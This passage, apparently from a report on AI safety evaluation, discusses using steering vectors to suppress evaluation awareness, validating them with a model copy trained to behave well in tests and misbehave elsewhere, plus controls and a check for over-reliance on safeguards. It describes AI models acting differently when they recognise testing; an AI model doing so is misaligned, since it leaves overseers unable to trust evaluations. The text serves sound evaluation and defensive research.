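For evaluation awareness, the best positive control is a copy of the model that developers have trained to behave well in tests and misbehave elsewhere. They run the copy through the same scenarios as the real model, with the steering vector at the same layer and strength. If the steering works, the copy should start to misbehave. Suppose it misbehaves in 60% of tasks that it takes to be real, 2% of tests without steering and 31% of tests with steering. The steering has recovered half of the hidden behaviour, since $(31-2)/(60-2) = 0.5$. If the real model shows no misbehaviour in 100 independent steered runs, the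 evaluator can be 95% confident that its rate of misbehaviour under steering is below about 3%. Correcting for the half that steering misses raises this upper bound to about 6%.

This correction assumes that the real model recognises tests in much the same way as the trained copy. Training might create an artificial cue that is easier to suppress. Success with the copy is therefore necessary, but it doesn't prove that the test will work on a model that learned to recognise tests by itself.

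Other controls are needed because steering can mislead in more than one direction:

| Result | Possible misleading cause | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour | The model still recognises the test | A trained copy that misbehaves only outside tests |
| Good behaviour | The steering has left the model unable to carry out the harm | Harmless tasks of equal difficulty, with the same steering |
| Bad behaviour | The push has damaged the model's refusals | Random vectors of the same length |

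A probe that reads the steered direction can't replace the trained copy, since steering changes its score directly.

### The case for imperfect controls

Every safeguard fails sometimes, and people can trust any of them too much. If that were a reason to reject steering, it would also be a reason to reject classifiers, human review and seat belts. The hypothetical steering vector that lets through 80 harmful requests instead of 100 prevents 20 harms. A company that leaves the vector off for fear of overconfidence accepts those 20 harms to avoid a mistake it could prevent by keeping better records.

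The case for using an unreliable control is strongest when there is no alternative. A small organisation running an open-weight model may have no money for a second model to check answers and no staff to review conversations. Steering costs it almost nothing, and if it would run the model anyway, it has no other safeguard to relax. Waiting for a control with a proven failure rate could leave it with no control for years. Bunn makes a similar point about guards, whose value depends on the threat. A force too small to stop ten attackers may still stop three. Similarly, a steering vector that a determined expert can defeat may still stop a careless user.

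Developers can also correct false beliefs about the control without giving it up. They can publish its failures alongside its average effect, and leave it switched on while giving it no credit in their safety assessment. Bunn proposes addressing uncertainty about guards by staging mock attacks and measuring how forces of different sizes perform. Downer criticises the way engineers calculate the benefits of redundancy but still considers redundancy indispensable.

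These are good reasons to use an imperfect control that passes its tests. They don't justify using a vector that makes the system worse even before anyone relies on it. They are also weaker when the alternative to releasing a model with the control is not releasing the model, because the control is then part of the reason people face the risk at all.

### The removal check

A team can find out whether it relies on a control by asking whether removing that control would change any release decision or other safeguard.

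To answer this question properly, the team needs to look at specific decisions, such as whether it would still release the model on the same date and to the same users, keep the classifier's threshold where it is, and have as many people reviewing conversations. It should also ask what it would have built or rehearsed if the control had never existed, because preparations that nobody made, such as training the pilots for the loss of all four engines, are easy to overlook.

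A team that would change nothing else because of a control can keep it for whatever direct benefit it has measured, without evidence for a larger claim. Any other change it makes because of the control needs evidence that supports that particular decision. For example, a team that loosened its classifier because it added a steering vector should compare the system from before both changes with the system after them, on the same demands. If it can't show that the new combination is at least as safe, it should restore the old threshold.

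Asking people for their opinion may not be enough, because they can come to depend on a safeguard without noticing. A stronger test is to give a second group of reviewers the same safety file without the control or any evidence for it. If they would delay a release that the first group approved, the control is affecting the decision. The equivalent on the night before the Challenger launch would have been to ask the four managers whether they would still approve the launch if the joint had only one O-ring. By Sagan's account, they would have said no, and somebody would then have had to ask whether the second ring worked in the cold.

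The same check applies to tests that use steering. If the developer would release the model without the results of the steered runs, those results are useful background. Otherwise, the developer needs a positive control on that model before treating good behaviour as a reason to release it. The developer should repeat the check over time, because a steering vector that began as an optional extra can become the reason for a later decision.
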